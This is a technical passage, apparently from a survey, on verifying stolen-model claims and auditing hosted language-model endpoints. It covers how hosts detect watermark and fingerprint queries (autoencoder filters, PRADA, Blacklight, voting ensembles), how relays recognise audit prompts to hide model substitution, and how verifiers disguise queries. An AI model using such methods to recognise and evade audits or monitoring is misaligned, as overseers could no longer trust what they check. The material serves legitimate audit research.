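Li and Zhang observed that earlier queries looked strange and reasonably took this as a sign that their features were distributed differently from those of the training images. But queries that look normal can also be distributed differently, as the picture with even colour values shows. High similarity limits how much signal the owner can have added, but only a test with detectors can show whether a program will find that signal.

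### What an AUC of 0.65 can hide

The AUC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, though a host uses only one. As the threshold falls, the detection rate and the false-positive rate both rise from 0 to 1. The AUC is the area under the curve of detection rate plotted against false-positive rate.

Suppose 30% of the verification queries have an obvious flaw and the other 70% are indistinguishable from ordinary inputs. When the evaluator compares a random query with a random ordinary input, the flawed queries always look more suspicious and the rest do so half the time. The AUC is therefore

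0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65.

This is the value that Li and Zhang obtained with their stronger detector and described as only slightly better than guessing. Yet the host in this example can catch 30% of the queries with no false positives. A different detector, with scores normally distributed and equally spread for both kinds of input, can have the same AUC and catch hardly anything at a low false-positive rate:

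| False-positive rate | Detection rate, 30% of queries flawed | Detection rate, normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 30.7% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 33.5% | 13.6% |

The difference is even larger when the host can group queries by account. If 30% of verification queries are unmistakable, a customer who sends ten has a 97% chance of sending at least one that identifies the account as a verifier's.

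A host can also sometimes filter out every query even when the AUC is 0.5. If half of the queries score higher than every ordinary input and the other half score lower, the AUC is exactly 0.5, but the host can catch them all by flagging both extremes. This could happen if some query prompts had unusually high perplexity and others unusually low.

Li and Zhang plotted the whole curve, and elsewhere in the paper they concede that a thief could detect a small number of their queries. The left-hand end of such a curve matters most to a verifier, because the false-positive rate there is low enough for a host to accept.

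### The Capsulation Attack Score

Li, Wang and Zhu, in *Measure and Countermeasure of the Capsulation Attack*, turn the AUC into a measure of security. A capsulation attack encloses the stolen model in a filter and leaves its weights alone. The Capsulation Attack Score is

2(1 − highest AUC),

where the highest AUC is that of the best possible detector. The score is 0 if this detector separates the two kinds of input perfectly and 1 if it can only guess.

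Evaluators cannot try every possible detector, so they measure security against the best one they have built. The resulting score is an upper bound on security, because a better detector may exist and would lower it.

The estimated score for Li and Zhang's blind watermark depends on the detector. It is 1 with their three-layer detector, which has an AUC of 0.5, and 0.70 with their stronger one, which has an AUC of 0.65. When a detector outputs only yes or no, its AUC equals its accuracy on a balanced test set, so the 89.40% accuracy that Lee and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 lowers the score to about 0.21.

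The bound strictly applies only to exact AUCs. In a small test, a useless detector can have a measured AUC above 0.5 by luck. With 100 queries and 100 ordinary inputs, the best of 20 independent detectors that guess at random will have a measured AUC of about 0.58 on average. The estimated score would then be about 0.85, although the true score against those detectors is 1. Choosing the best detector on one part of the data and measuring its AUC on another avoids this error.

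The 2023 evaluation compared five kinds of query on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech101, a collection of photographs of objects in 101 categories:

- random noise;
- images with pixel values outside the normal range;
- photographs with a visible stamp;
- photographs with a faint hidden pattern;
- unaltered training images with labels computed from their hashes, as in the inverse-backdoor scheme.

The host received equal numbers of verification queries and ordinary images. Li and colleagues gave it four simple classifiers: nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, logistic regression and a shallow neural network. The scores, averaged over the three datasets, were lower for more complex classifiers and when the host had more examples. The unaltered images scored highest because none of the classifiers could distinguish them from ordinary ones.

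The neural network then screened queries to marked models with 100 trigger images each. Queries with lower scores were easier to block without losing accuracy on ordinary images. The inverse-backdoor queries received their secret labels even when the host had many examples.

None of the four classifiers checked whether the stolen model's answer fit the image, so the high score of the unaltered images shows only that these classifiers could not distinguish them from ordinary queries by their pixels.

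### Eleven schemes and one kind of detector

Lee and colleagues tested a much wider range of schemes, and their detector did use the model's answer. They marked models with eleven schemes on each of five datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and TinyImageNet), which gave 55 models. The filter works as follows:

1. The host trains a separate autoencoder for each class, using only ordinary images of that class.
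2. When an image arrives, the stolen model labels it.
3. The autoencoder for that label redraws the image. If the model answers "cat", the cat autoencoder does the work.
4. The filter applies three distance measures to judge how well the image fits the class, and flags it if the fit is too poor.

They set the thresholds so that the filter would flag at most 0.1% of the autoencoders' training images. They then tested it on equal numbers of verification queries and ordinary images. Its accuracy reached 85% for 38 of the 55 models.

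Because the test sets were balanced, the accuracy a again fixes the gap between the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f:

d − f = 2a − 1.

An accuracy of 85% means that the detection rate exceeds the false-positive rate by 70 percentage points. The total variation distance between the queries and ordinary inputs, as they appear to a host that holds the model, is therefore at least 0.70.

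An 85% accurate filter doesn't necessarily stop the owner from proving the claim. If it flags no customers, it catches 70% of the verification queries. If the host returns random labels for those, a ten-class model with a match rate of 0.95 would still give the expected answer about 36% of the time, and the owner would need about 45 queries to prove the claim. To defeat a trigger set of 100 images, the filter would have to catch 80% of the queries, which requires 90% accuracy if false positives are negligible. If they aren't, a filter with the same accuracy catches more of the queries but also flags more customers.

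### Why the blind watermark did worse in the later test

The two studies tested the blind watermark with detectors that had different information:

| Detector | What it examined | Example queries for training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhang, three layers | The image | Yes | AUC 0.5 |
| Li and Zhang, ResNet-18 | Features of the image from a trained network | Yes | AUC 0.65 |
| Lee and colleagues, autoencoders | The image and the model's answer | None | Accuracy 79.35% to 94.75% |

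Part of the explanation is that Li and Zhang's three-layer detector resembled the network that their encoder was trained to fool. But the autoencoders also had an advantage because Li and Zhang give each encoded photograph a random label. A photograph of a ship may therefore go to the autoencoder for frogs, which was not trained to reconstruct ships. It would reconstruct the photograph badly even if the encoder had hidden the logo perfectly.

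Label change, which gives an unaltered photograph a wrong label, helps to separate the effect of the wrong labels from that of the encoder's alterations. The filter identified label-change queries with an accuracy of 55.5% to 85.5%, depending on the dataset. Its accuracy on blind-watermark queries was above 85.5% on four of the five datasets. If the hidden logo left no trace, the two kinds of query should have been about equally hard to detect, so the encoder's alterations probably also made the images easier to detect. The comparison is approximate because the models may have differed in how reliably they gave the secret labels.

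### Detecting photographs that nobody altered

The filter can detect label-change queries, even though the pictures are ordinary, because it also uses the marked model's answer. If the secret label for a photograph of a dog is "cat", the filter sends the photograph to the cat autoencoder and detects the query from the poor fit.

A simple calculation shows that this could account for the whole result. Suppose the filter flags 80% of images that go to the wrong autoencoder and 5% of those that go to the right one. The model gives the secret wrong label for every query and classifies 93% of ordinary images correctly. The filter then catches 80% of the queries. Among ordinary images it flags

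0.07 × 80% + 0.93 × 5% ≈ 10%,

so its accuracy on a balanced set is about 85%, close to the highest that Lee and colleagues found. If the autoencoders are poor at telling classes apart and flag only 20% of the images sent to the wrong one, the accuracy is 57%, near the bottom of the range.

The calculation also suggests that the owner's queries are harder to filter out when the model is less accurate. If the model classified only 60% of ordinary images correctly, many of the customers' photographs would also go to the wrong autoencoder. The filter that catches 80% of the queries would then flag 35% of ordinary images, and its accuracy would fall to 72.5%.

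An evaluator can check the explanation by running the same photographs through the filter with their correct labels. If the detection rate falls to the false-positive rate, the images are well hidden and the filter was detecting them by their secret labels. Lee and colleagues published only overall accuracies, which do not show whether the image or the label led to detection.

Their result also limits the Capsulation Attack Score for unaltered images with wrong labels. The score can be at most 0.89 at an accuracy of 55.5%, and at most 0.29 at 85.5%. The inverse-backdoor queries are nearly the same as these images, except that in a ten-class task about one in ten gets its correct label by chance. The true score for inverse-backdoor queries may therefore be far lower than the 2023 evaluation suggests.

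### False positives on fresh images

The 0.1% limit on false positives applied to the autoencoders' own training images. An autoencoder can learn to reconstruct these images better than new ones, so a threshold set on them may be too strict for new images.

One of the 55 results shows that this happened. When the queries were pictures from an unrelated subject and the ordinary images came from TinyImageNet, the filter's accuracy was 39.4%, worse than guessing. Rearranging the equation for balanced accuracy gives

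f = 1 + d − 2 × 0.394 = 0.212 + d.

The filter must have flagged at least 21% of the ordinary images, more than 200 times the intended limit, even if it caught none of the queries. It also flagged ordinary images more often than queries. Simple pictures can be easy to redraw whatever their subject, as handwritten digits were for Namba and Sakuma's autoencoder.

TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10, so each autoencoder had little data to learn from. Classifiers also make many mistakes on its 200 classes, and each mistake sends a customer's photograph to the wrong autoencoder.

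The filter's 79.35% accuracy against the blind watermark on TinyImageNet is less impressive if it also flagged about 21% of customers' ordinary photographs. At that rate, it would have caught about 80% of the queries. The host could relax the thresholds to flag fewer photographs, but the filter would then miss more queries, and the published accuracies do not show how many.

In the example with a 93% accurate model, the filter flags about 10% of ordinary images, but fewer than 5% of customers would lose a correct label. An evaluator should therefore report the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs as well as the false-positive rate, especially when the detector uses the model's answer.

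## Sending the queries without exposing them as a group

A host that cannot identify any single verification query may still notice the account that sends them. Suppose an owner opens an account, uploads 100 photographs exactly two seconds apart, and never returns. Each photograph could have come from an ordinary customer, but few customers behave like this.

### What a sequence reveals

Large hosts already search their traffic for coordinated accounts, mainly to stop distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company traced over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three other AI developers. Some accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic linked others through internet addresses and request metadata. One prompt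 asked the model to act as an expert data analyst. A single request like this is unremarkable, but receiving tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggests coordination.

A verifier would send too few queries to be exposed by volume alone. Most of the tests described so far need a few hundred exchanges at most, while the smallest of the three campaigns involved more than 150,000. However, a shared payment card or regular timing can link ten accounts as easily as a thousand.

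Repeated wording can also help a host recognize the queries as a group. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) identifies language models by how often they give each possible one-token answer to a probe. A short audit sends each of eight probes about a dozen times, for a total of about a hundred queries. A host could find these repetitions by counting identical prompts.

An unusual mix of topics may also expose a set of queries as a group. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested a monitor on real chat traffic and found that it detected coordinated shifts in topic rather than theft. A customer benchmarking a model from ten accounts looked like a distiller to the monitor. An auditor sending mathematics questions from ten accounts probably would too, and a cheating relay could then give all ten accounts the genuine model.

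### Detectors that remember earlier queries

*PRADA* (2018) describes a detector for model theft that keeps a separate history for each client. For every new image, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier image that received the same label. It checks whether these distances follow a normal distribution, as they roughly do for ordinary clients. The check starts only after about 100 queries.

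Most of the simulated thefts began with natural pictures and continued with synthetic variations of them. On handwritten digits, the first 100 pictures were natural, and PRADA raised the alarm after 120 to 140 queries. On traffic signs, the first 430 were natural, and PRADA raised no alarm before the variations began. One method of theft went undetected on traffic signs unless PRADA used a stricter threshold, which also flagged many innocent sequences in which a car photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached.

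PRADA would therefore have little to detect in a set of different, unaltered photographs. A verifier could also avoid the check by sending fewer than 100 queries from each account, and according to the PRADA paper, a thief with enough accounts can do the same.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compare each image with earlier ones from every account. Their detector looks for attackers who send many slightly different versions of one picture to find a change that fools the model. For CIFAR-10 photographs, it works as follows:

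1. Round the colour values coarsely, in steps of 50 levels.
2. Slide a window of 20 consecutive values along the image and compute a hash for each of its 3,053 positions.
3. Keep the 50 largest hashes.
4. Flag the image if it shares more than 25 of them with any earlier image.

Blacklight detected every attack in the main tests, usually within seven queries, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. It would also catch a verifier who sends the same trigger image twice.

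A marked photograph and its unmarked original are harder to link. Suppose the colour values are evenly spread and change independently. If the mark changes half of them by one level, about 1% cross a rounding boundary, and 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of the windows stay the same. The two images then share about 40 of their 50 hashes, and Blacklight links them. If every value changes by four levels, only 0.92²⁰, or 19%, of the windows stay the same, which is too few for Blacklight to link the images at its default threshold. Real pictures would share more hashes, because neighbouring values in smooth areas tend to cross a boundary together.

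Blacklight deletes its query history every day or two. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who waited for a reset after each rejection needed 1,092 resets on average with the fastest method, or about three years at one reset a day. A verifier who sends an image and its marked version needs to wait for only one reset, between the two queries. But a host that expects such pairs can keep its query history longer.

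Blacklight would miss different photographs that carry the same faint pattern, since their pixel windows differ. To detect them, the host would have to combine evidence from many queries. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) does this for language models by comparing a whole window of traffic, possibly from several users, with ordinary traffic.

### How many queries to send

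More queries make the statistics more reliable but give the host more to examine. In Bruckner's test, the equal error rate (where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) fell from just under 11% with eight probes to 7.3% with all 40. If each probe is repeated equally often, that improvement takes five times as many queries.

An earlier example shows the trade-off. It used a weak image signal that raises the match rate from 10% to 30% and shifts a normally distributed feature by 0.2 standard deviations. Here the verifier sends all its queries in one batch from one account, and again limits the risk of a false accusation to 0.001. The host averages the feature over each account's batch, flags the 1% of ordinary accounts with the highest averages, and changes every answer to a flagged account.

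| Queries | Power if the host does not flag the account | Chance that the host flags the account | Chance that the test succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 56% | 9% | 51% |
| 50 | 86% | 18% | 70% |
| 60 | 91% | 22% | 71% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 62% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 69% | 31% |

About 60 queries give the best chance of success. Beyond that, the extra exposure costs the verifier more than it gains in statistical power.

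### Accounts, timing and cover traffic

The verifier can do better by dividing its queries among several accounts. If it sends 100 queries from four accounts, 25 from each, the host has a 9% chance of flagging each account. One flagged account no longer ruins the test, and the chance of success rises from 62% to about 95%. If the host links the accounts and pools their queries, the chance of success falls back to 62%. Accounts that already belong to unrelated customers are harder to link than four accounts the verifier opened on the same day.

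Another option is to mix the queries with ordinary ones. With n verification queries and m ordinary ones, the shift in the average, measured in standard errors, is

0.2n / √(n + m).

Sending three ordinary queries for each verification query halves this number. If the verifier adds 300 ordinary queries to its 100 verification queries on a single account, the host flags the account 9% of the time, and the test succeeds about 90% of the time.

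This dilution works against a host that averages, but not against one that searches for near-duplicates or repeated prompts. The ordinary queries must also resemble the customers' inputs. *PRADA* estimates that a thief would need three to ten dummy queries for every useful one to evade its detector. Simple dummies, such as random noise, did not work.

Sending queries slowly and at irregular times avoids a suspicious burst, and the host may delete its records of the early queries before the test ends. But if the test lasts for months, the host may also replace its model partway through, and the answers would then come from more than one model.

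### When to stop

Sending queries one at a time also makes the host answer the first before it sees the last, and lets the verifier stop as soon as it has enough evidence. A standard method for deciding when to stop is the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running score. If the match rate is 0.30 for the owner's model and 0.10 for an unrelated one, each match adds ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.10 to the score and each miss adds ln(0.70/0.90) = −0.25. The verifier claims the model as the owner's if the score reaches ln(0.95/0.001) = 6.86 and gives up if it falls to ln(0.05/0.999) = −2.99.

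If the model is the owner's, this takes a little over 40 queries on average, compared with 71 for a test of fixed size with the same error rates. For a model that isn't the owner's, the average is a little over 25. In the example above, the host flags 26% of accounts that send 71 verification queries but only 14% of those that send 40.

The verifier must choose the stopping rule before it starts. If it applied a fixed-size test after every answer and stopped at the first success, its risk of a false accusation would exceed 0.001. Repeating a failed test with new queries also raises the risk, to about 0.01 after ten attempts.

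### Why queries are used up

An owner has to show some of its queries and their expected answers to prove its claim in court. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *iSeal* that the thief may see these and share them with other thieves, who can train their copies to forget the answers. A host can also train a filter on the disclosed queries, or store their hashes permanently and recognise the queries whenever they are sent again.

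Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore recommend assuming that a query becomes public, and so useless, after one test. The owner needs many queries in reserve, but teaching a model many random answers damages it. In their experiments, performance dropped significantly after the model was taught 256 English prompts with random answers. They then chose answers that were unusual but sensible, just outside the set of most likely words, and planted 24,576 pairs in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without significantly reducing its performance.

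More than 60% of the 8,192 planted pairs still worked after the model was trained further on other data. The method guarantees that an unrelated model gives the secret answer to at most a third of the prompts on average, provided the random choices stay secret. At those rates, a test needs about 72 queries by the usual formula, so the 8,192 pairs would last for 113 tests.

The owner should not put used queries back into the reserve. Wu and colleagues suggest drawing a different subset of 20 queries from a reusable pool for each test. But if the pool has 200 queries and the owner has already disclosed 20, the next random subset will contain two disclosed queries on average.

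In *iSeal*, a trusted authority holds a secret key that turns ordinary texts into coded prompts, and the owner trains the model to recover the texts. The judge uses a different text each time. Disclosing a few pairs of texts and prompts is meant to reveal nothing useful about the others, but a host might still learn to recognise coded prompts as a group.

Owners can also use up their secret queries more slowly by disclosing only some at a time. Adi and colleagues suggest planting several trigger sets and releasing one per dispute, though planting too many reduces the model's accuracy. A time-stamped commitment, such as the Merkle root described earlier, proves that the owner chose the undisclosed queries before the dispute.

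They also outline a proof that keeps half of a trigger set secret. The owner commits to all the images and labels, and a hash of the commitments determines which half to open. Anyone can check that the opened labels are wrong. If the owner had included 20 images with correct labels, the chance that none of them would be opened is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. For the other half, the owner uses a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the images, that the model gives enough of the committed labels. Both sides need the model itself to construct this proof, so if the model is available only through the host's service, the owner still has to send the images, and the host sees them.

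### A host that outvotes the stolen model

A host can also defeat a test without detecting any queries. In 2018, Hitaj and Mancini trained seven classifiers of handwritten digits, each with its own trigger set of ten abstract images. Every classifier was over 99% accurate and gave the expected label for all ten of its own triggers. They put all seven behind one interface that returned the most common answer, choosing at random if all seven differed. An owner could then confirm, on average, at most 25.5% of its trigger set, or 34% when the interface used three classifiers.

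The other classifiers had never seen the owner's triggers, so their answers were close to guesses. If they guessed uniformly among ten labels and the interface broke every tie at random, the expected label would win 32% of the time with seven classifiers and 43% with three. The measured rates are lower, but with so few triggers the difference could be due to chance. On ordinary digits the classifiers almost always agree, so customers still get correct answers.

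An owner who requires nearly every trigger to match would fail to recognise the model from these results. But the match rates are well above the 10% expected from an innocent service, so about 112 different triggers would be enough to recognise a model among seven, and about 51 would be enough among three. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Hitaj and Mancini give a match rate of around 15% with seven models. An innocent service would match a random label about once in 1,000 queries, so two matches in 30 would support a claim.

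To use voting, the host has to obtain several good models for the same task, and with seven models each customer's query takes about seven times as much computation. Three models need less than half the computation of seven, but they leave the owner more evidence. The method also works on language models. In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) suppressed most secret answers by combining three models.

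Hosts that license differently marked copies of one model may pool their copies and use voting to remove the secret answers. To counter this, Nasery and colleagues plant each secret pair in a random selection of the copies, so that any few copies have some pairs in common. Voting cannot remove a secret answer that all the pooled copies give. In a simulation with 2,048 copies, each copy received each pair with probability 0.243, so three copies would share about 1.4% of the pairs, or 29 out of 2,048. With more than 2,048 pairs, the owner nearly always identified at least one of the three pooled copies.

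The number of pairs that guarantees success grows steeply with the number of pooled copies. In the published bound, it is about a million times larger for seven copies than for three. The owner also has to send every pair to the host, and 2,048 queries are much harder to hide than 60. Shared pairs also do not help if the host combines models from owners who have not coordinated their marks, as in the experiment with digits.

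## Auditing a hosted language model with ordinary prompts

A relay that sells access to an expensive language model may answer some or all requests with a cheaper one. An auditor has to hide which prompts belong to the audit, because a relay that recognises them can send only those to the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes relays that match incoming prompts against known benchmark questions, or that substitute less often when a customer's requests look like an audit. The software for this is easy to get, and 11 of the 17 unofficial relays that Zhang and colleagues identified run on open-source systems with request routing built in. They did not contact the relays during their audit, because a warning could have changed how the endpoints behaved.

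Suppose a relay sends a share ρ of ordinary requests to the cheap model and recognises a share d of the audit prompts. The cheap model then answers a share

ε = ρ(1 − d)

of the auditor's requests. A relay that replaces the model on every ordinary request but recognises 90% of the audit prompts looks to the auditor like one that substitutes 10% of the time. An audit therefore has to be able to detect partial substitution, even if the auditor suspects the relay of substituting every time.

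### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

A single answer proves little, because language models choose their words partly at random. Cai and colleagues switched off the randomness and compared commercial services with their own copies of two models on 100 prompts, but the outputs never matched exactly. Small differences in hardware and software can change a word. Asking the model its name doesn't help either, because the relay can instruct a cheap model to give the expensive one's name.

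Gao and colleagues therefore compare whole groups of answers. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference copy, several times each. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions where the two have the same token or character. The distance between the groups, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

average match within the reference group + average match within the endpoint group − 2 × average match between the groups.

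Suppose the reference returns "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the endpoint returns "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". If each word counts as one position, two answers from the same source match in two positions, and answers from different sources match in 0.5 positions on average. The distance is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

To see whether a distance of 3 is unusual, the auditor shuffles the answers between the groups and recalculates the distance. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways, with distances of 3, 0 and −3. Even identical models would produce the largest value a third of the time, so the auditor needs more answers.

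With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of a model, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Some of these versions added watermarks to their text, and others were quantised, meaning they stored each weight in fewer bits to save money. When Gao and colleagues replaced the model with a different one, the test always detected the change, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

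The prompts in this experiment would be easy to recognise because each began with the same instruction to continue a paragraph, followed by a fragment of Wikipedia. An auditor can use other prompts, but the test repeats each of them, and a relay can count repetitions. The test is also weak against partial substitution. When Cai and colleagues mixed answers from quantised 70-billion-parameter Llama models with genuine ones, 20% substitution reduced the test's power to about 5%, no better than chance.

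### One answer per prompt

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a way to avoid the repetition. The auditor asks the endpoint each question only once and asks its own copy 100 times, where the relay can't see. The test has five steps:

1. Choose 100 different prompts. The experiments used real messages from WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations.
2. Get one answer to each from the endpoint and 100 from the reference copy, with the same settings.
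3. Score every answer by its log-rank. At each position, the reference model orders all possible tokens by probability. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer used.
4. For each prompt, find where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 reference scores.
5. Test whether these positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the models are the same.

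Take an answer of four tokens with ranks 1, 1, 2 and 4. The logarithms are 0, 0, 0.69 and 1.39, so the score is 0.52. The position among m reference answers is

r = (number of lower scores + U × number of equal scores) / m,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 71 of the 100 reference answers score lower, four score the same and U is 0.5, then r = 0.73.

An unusually high position means that the endpoint chose words the reference model considers unlikely. One high value is no cause for concern, because a quarter of an honest endpoint's answers should be above 0.75. The Cramér–von Mises test checks all n positions together. It sorts them and compares the i-th smallest, r₍ᵢ₎, with its evenly spaced target:

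ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)².

Here are two invented endpoints with five prompts each:

| Target | Honest endpoint | Suspect endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The first column of results gives ω² = 0.02 and the second gives 0.88. With five prompts, an honest endpoint's ω² exceeds about 0.45 only 5% of the time, so the auditor would flag the suspect.

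With 100 requests to the endpoint, this test detected 4-bit versions of three small models more often than the MMD test did. Averaged over substitution rates from 0 to 100%, its power was 0.39 versus 0.21 for Gemma, 0.64 versus 0.63 for Llama, and 0.59 versus 0.50 for Mistral. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions, which behave almost like the originals.

The rank-based test was also less sensitive to formatting. One commercial service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. The MMD test flagged this service every time before the researchers restored the space, and 21% of the time afterward. The rank-based test flagged it 19% of the time without the correction.

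A filter has little to detect in a single realistic prompt, and sending each prompt only once leaves no repetitions to count. But nobody tested this concealment against a provider that tries to detect audits. The simulated provider substituted models at random, without looking at the prompt. The paper acknowledges that a provider who knew the method might send the genuine model only the prompts on which the cheaper model's answers would reveal the substitution. Both Cai and colleagues and Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, point out that a publicly known set or distribution of prompts weakens an audit because a dishonest provider can prepare for it.

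### Choosing the number of queries in advance

A fixed number of requests may be more than an audit needs if two models differ a lot, and too few if they are similar. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, an audit that estimates how many requests are needed before it contacts the suspect endpoint. IRIS asks for random output, such as 16 random bits or eight random digits, because language models are bad at producing randomness and each has its own biases, such as a tendency to start with a particular digit.

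The auditor first collects such strings from a trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart from 179 features, such as how often each symbol appears and how long the runs are. A small pilot then measures how fast the error falls as the auditor averages over more answers. Error here means 1 − AUC, with the AUC comparing batches from the substitute with batches from the genuine model. IRIS fits

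ln(error) ≈ a − I·m,

where m is the number of queries and I is the rate of improvement. If the error is 20% with one query, 10% with two and 5% with three, it halves each time, and six queries bring it below 1%. IRIS uses cautious estimates of a and I, because such extrapolations tend to be optimistic. On 17 models available through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, eight queries were enough for an AUC of 0.99 when the substitute answered every request.

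For partial substitution, IRIS counts "tells", which are answers that the genuine model would rarely give. Let α be the share of tells among the genuine model's answers, q the share among the substitute's, and f the share in the audit. The estimated substitution rate is

ε = (f − α)/(q − α).

Suppose α is 5%, q is 65%, and 18 of 80 answers are tells. Then f is 22.5%, and the estimated substitution rate is 0.175/0.60, or 29%. An honest endpoint would produce that many tells less than once in a million audits. If the auditor has no sample of the substitute, q is unknown, but it can't exceed 1, so the relay must be substituting at least about 18% of the time by the same estimate.

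In simulated audits with 80 queries, IRIS detected a 30% substitution rate with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. Power fell to 0.30 at 10% substitution and 0.11 at 5%. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs, mostly close relatives or models with few distinctive habits, which a preliminary check had marked as too hard to distinguish. The estimated substitution rate was typically within four percentage points of the true rate.

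The estimated budgets were often too small. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin aimed for a power of 0.9 against 30% substitution, the average IRIS budget was 112 queries. The average power was 0.73, and fewer than a fifth of the pairs reached the target. Each pair had only about 33 answers for calibration, so an auditor should collect more answers before relying on the budget.

Substitution in bursts is harder still to detect. In one simulation with 80 queries, IRIS always detected a relay that substituted another model on 30% of requests, chosen independently. When the relay switched models in blocks of about 16 requests, IRIS detected it 77% of the time, because neighbouring answers no longer provided independent evidence.

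### Honest endpoints with different settings

A provider can serve the advertised model and still produce unusual answers. It may choose a different temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. It may also add a system prompt, a hidden instruction before the customer's message, or apply a penalty for repeating words. IRIS is not meant to flag temperature changes, but in one test it flagged 8% of audits after a small change and 30% after a large one. When the provider turned randomness off, IRIS flagged 60% of audits, not far below the 78% it flagged when the provider served a different model.

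Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the observation that a change of settings shifts the whole batch of answers, whereas partial substitution adds a few odd ones. Their audit sends each of 200 ordinary prompts once and calculates how surprising each answer is to the auditor's own copy of the model. A token's surprisal is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave it. The score of an answer is

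z = (total surprisal − expected total) / standard deviation.

If the expected total under the model is 24 with a standard deviation of 6, an answer with a total of 45 has z = 3.5. All these quantities depend on the temperature, which the auditor doesn't know. API-TAIL therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. It then counts the answers with z above 3.

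To set the threshold, the auditor runs its own copy of the model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. For each combination, it finds the number of odd answers that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time, and it uses the highest of these numbers as the threshold. An endpoint fails only if it gives more odd answers than this threshold.

Mei and colleagues tested this on 26 honest endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. No endpoint's false-alarm rate exceeded 6.9%. The range of settings covered in calibration matters. For example, the Qwen developer's service applies a presence penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens that have already appeared. When the calibration left out penalties, API-TAIL flagged that service in 27% of audits with short answers.

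To measure power, they mixed answers from cheaper models into the batches, testing 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and answer length. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the combinations, and the median was 0.99. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model, was the hardest substitute to detect. With 200 requests and short answers, API-TAIL detected 10% substitution with a power of only 0.33. The threshold was seven odd answers, so if the genuine model produced none, about eight of the 20 substituted answers would have to be odd. At 5% substitution, eight of the ten would have to be odd, and the power was 0.09. Long answers from the Qwen developer's own service for the older release were harder still to detect, with a power of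 at most 0.07 even with 400 requests and 25% substitution.

The older tests fared worse when they had to tolerate the same range of settings. With 200 requests and short answers, adapted versions of the MMD and rank-based tests had no power against 10% substitution by each advertised model's main substitute. Their better results elsewhere depend on the assumption that the auditor knows the endpoint's settings.

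### Special probes and user-like prompts

The four audits make different compromises between efficiency and concealment:

| Audit | Requests to the endpoint | Prompts | What the auditor needs | Evidence on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test | About 250 | 25 prompts, each repeated | Reference answers | No test |
| Rank-based test | 100 | Different user messages | The model's weights | No test |
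| IRIS | 80 for partial substitution | One request for random output, repeated | Reference answers | A classifier flagged most wordings |
| API-TAIL | 200 | Different user messages, code and mathematics | The model's weights | No test |

IRIS needs very few queries to detect a relay that replaces the model completely. For partial substitution, special probes have no clear advantage over ordinary prompts. Against 10% substitution, API-TAIL's median power was about 0.88 with 100 requests, while IRIS averaged 0.30 with 80. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and IRIS used a stricter false-alarm threshold. API-TAIL also uses much longer answers and needs the model's weights.

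Of the four, only IRIS had designers who measured how recognisable its prompts are. They trained a simple text classifier on 13 plain requests for random output, and it flagged all 13. It also flagged three of four disguised versions, such as a request to assign items to groups A and B. A separate filter, which looked for answers made up only of bits, missed every answer when the prompt asked the model to put the bits inside a line of a device log. Rotating such disguises would make a simple filter less useful, but Zhang, Zhang and Qin acknowledge that a relay that analyses the meaning of prompts could still recognise them. They suggest asking for a short random string at the start of the answer to a real task.

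A relay that recognises an auditor's probes can cancel out any saving in queries. If it substitutes another model on 30% of ordinary requests but recognises 90% of the probes and answers those with the genuine model, the substitution rate on the probes falls to 3%. According to the analysis behind IRIS, the number of queries needed scales between 1/ε and 1/ε², where ε is the substitution rate, depending on how distinctive the substitute's answers are. An audit that needed 80 queries would then need between 800 and 8,000. A relay that recognised every probe would pass the audit however many probes the auditor sent.

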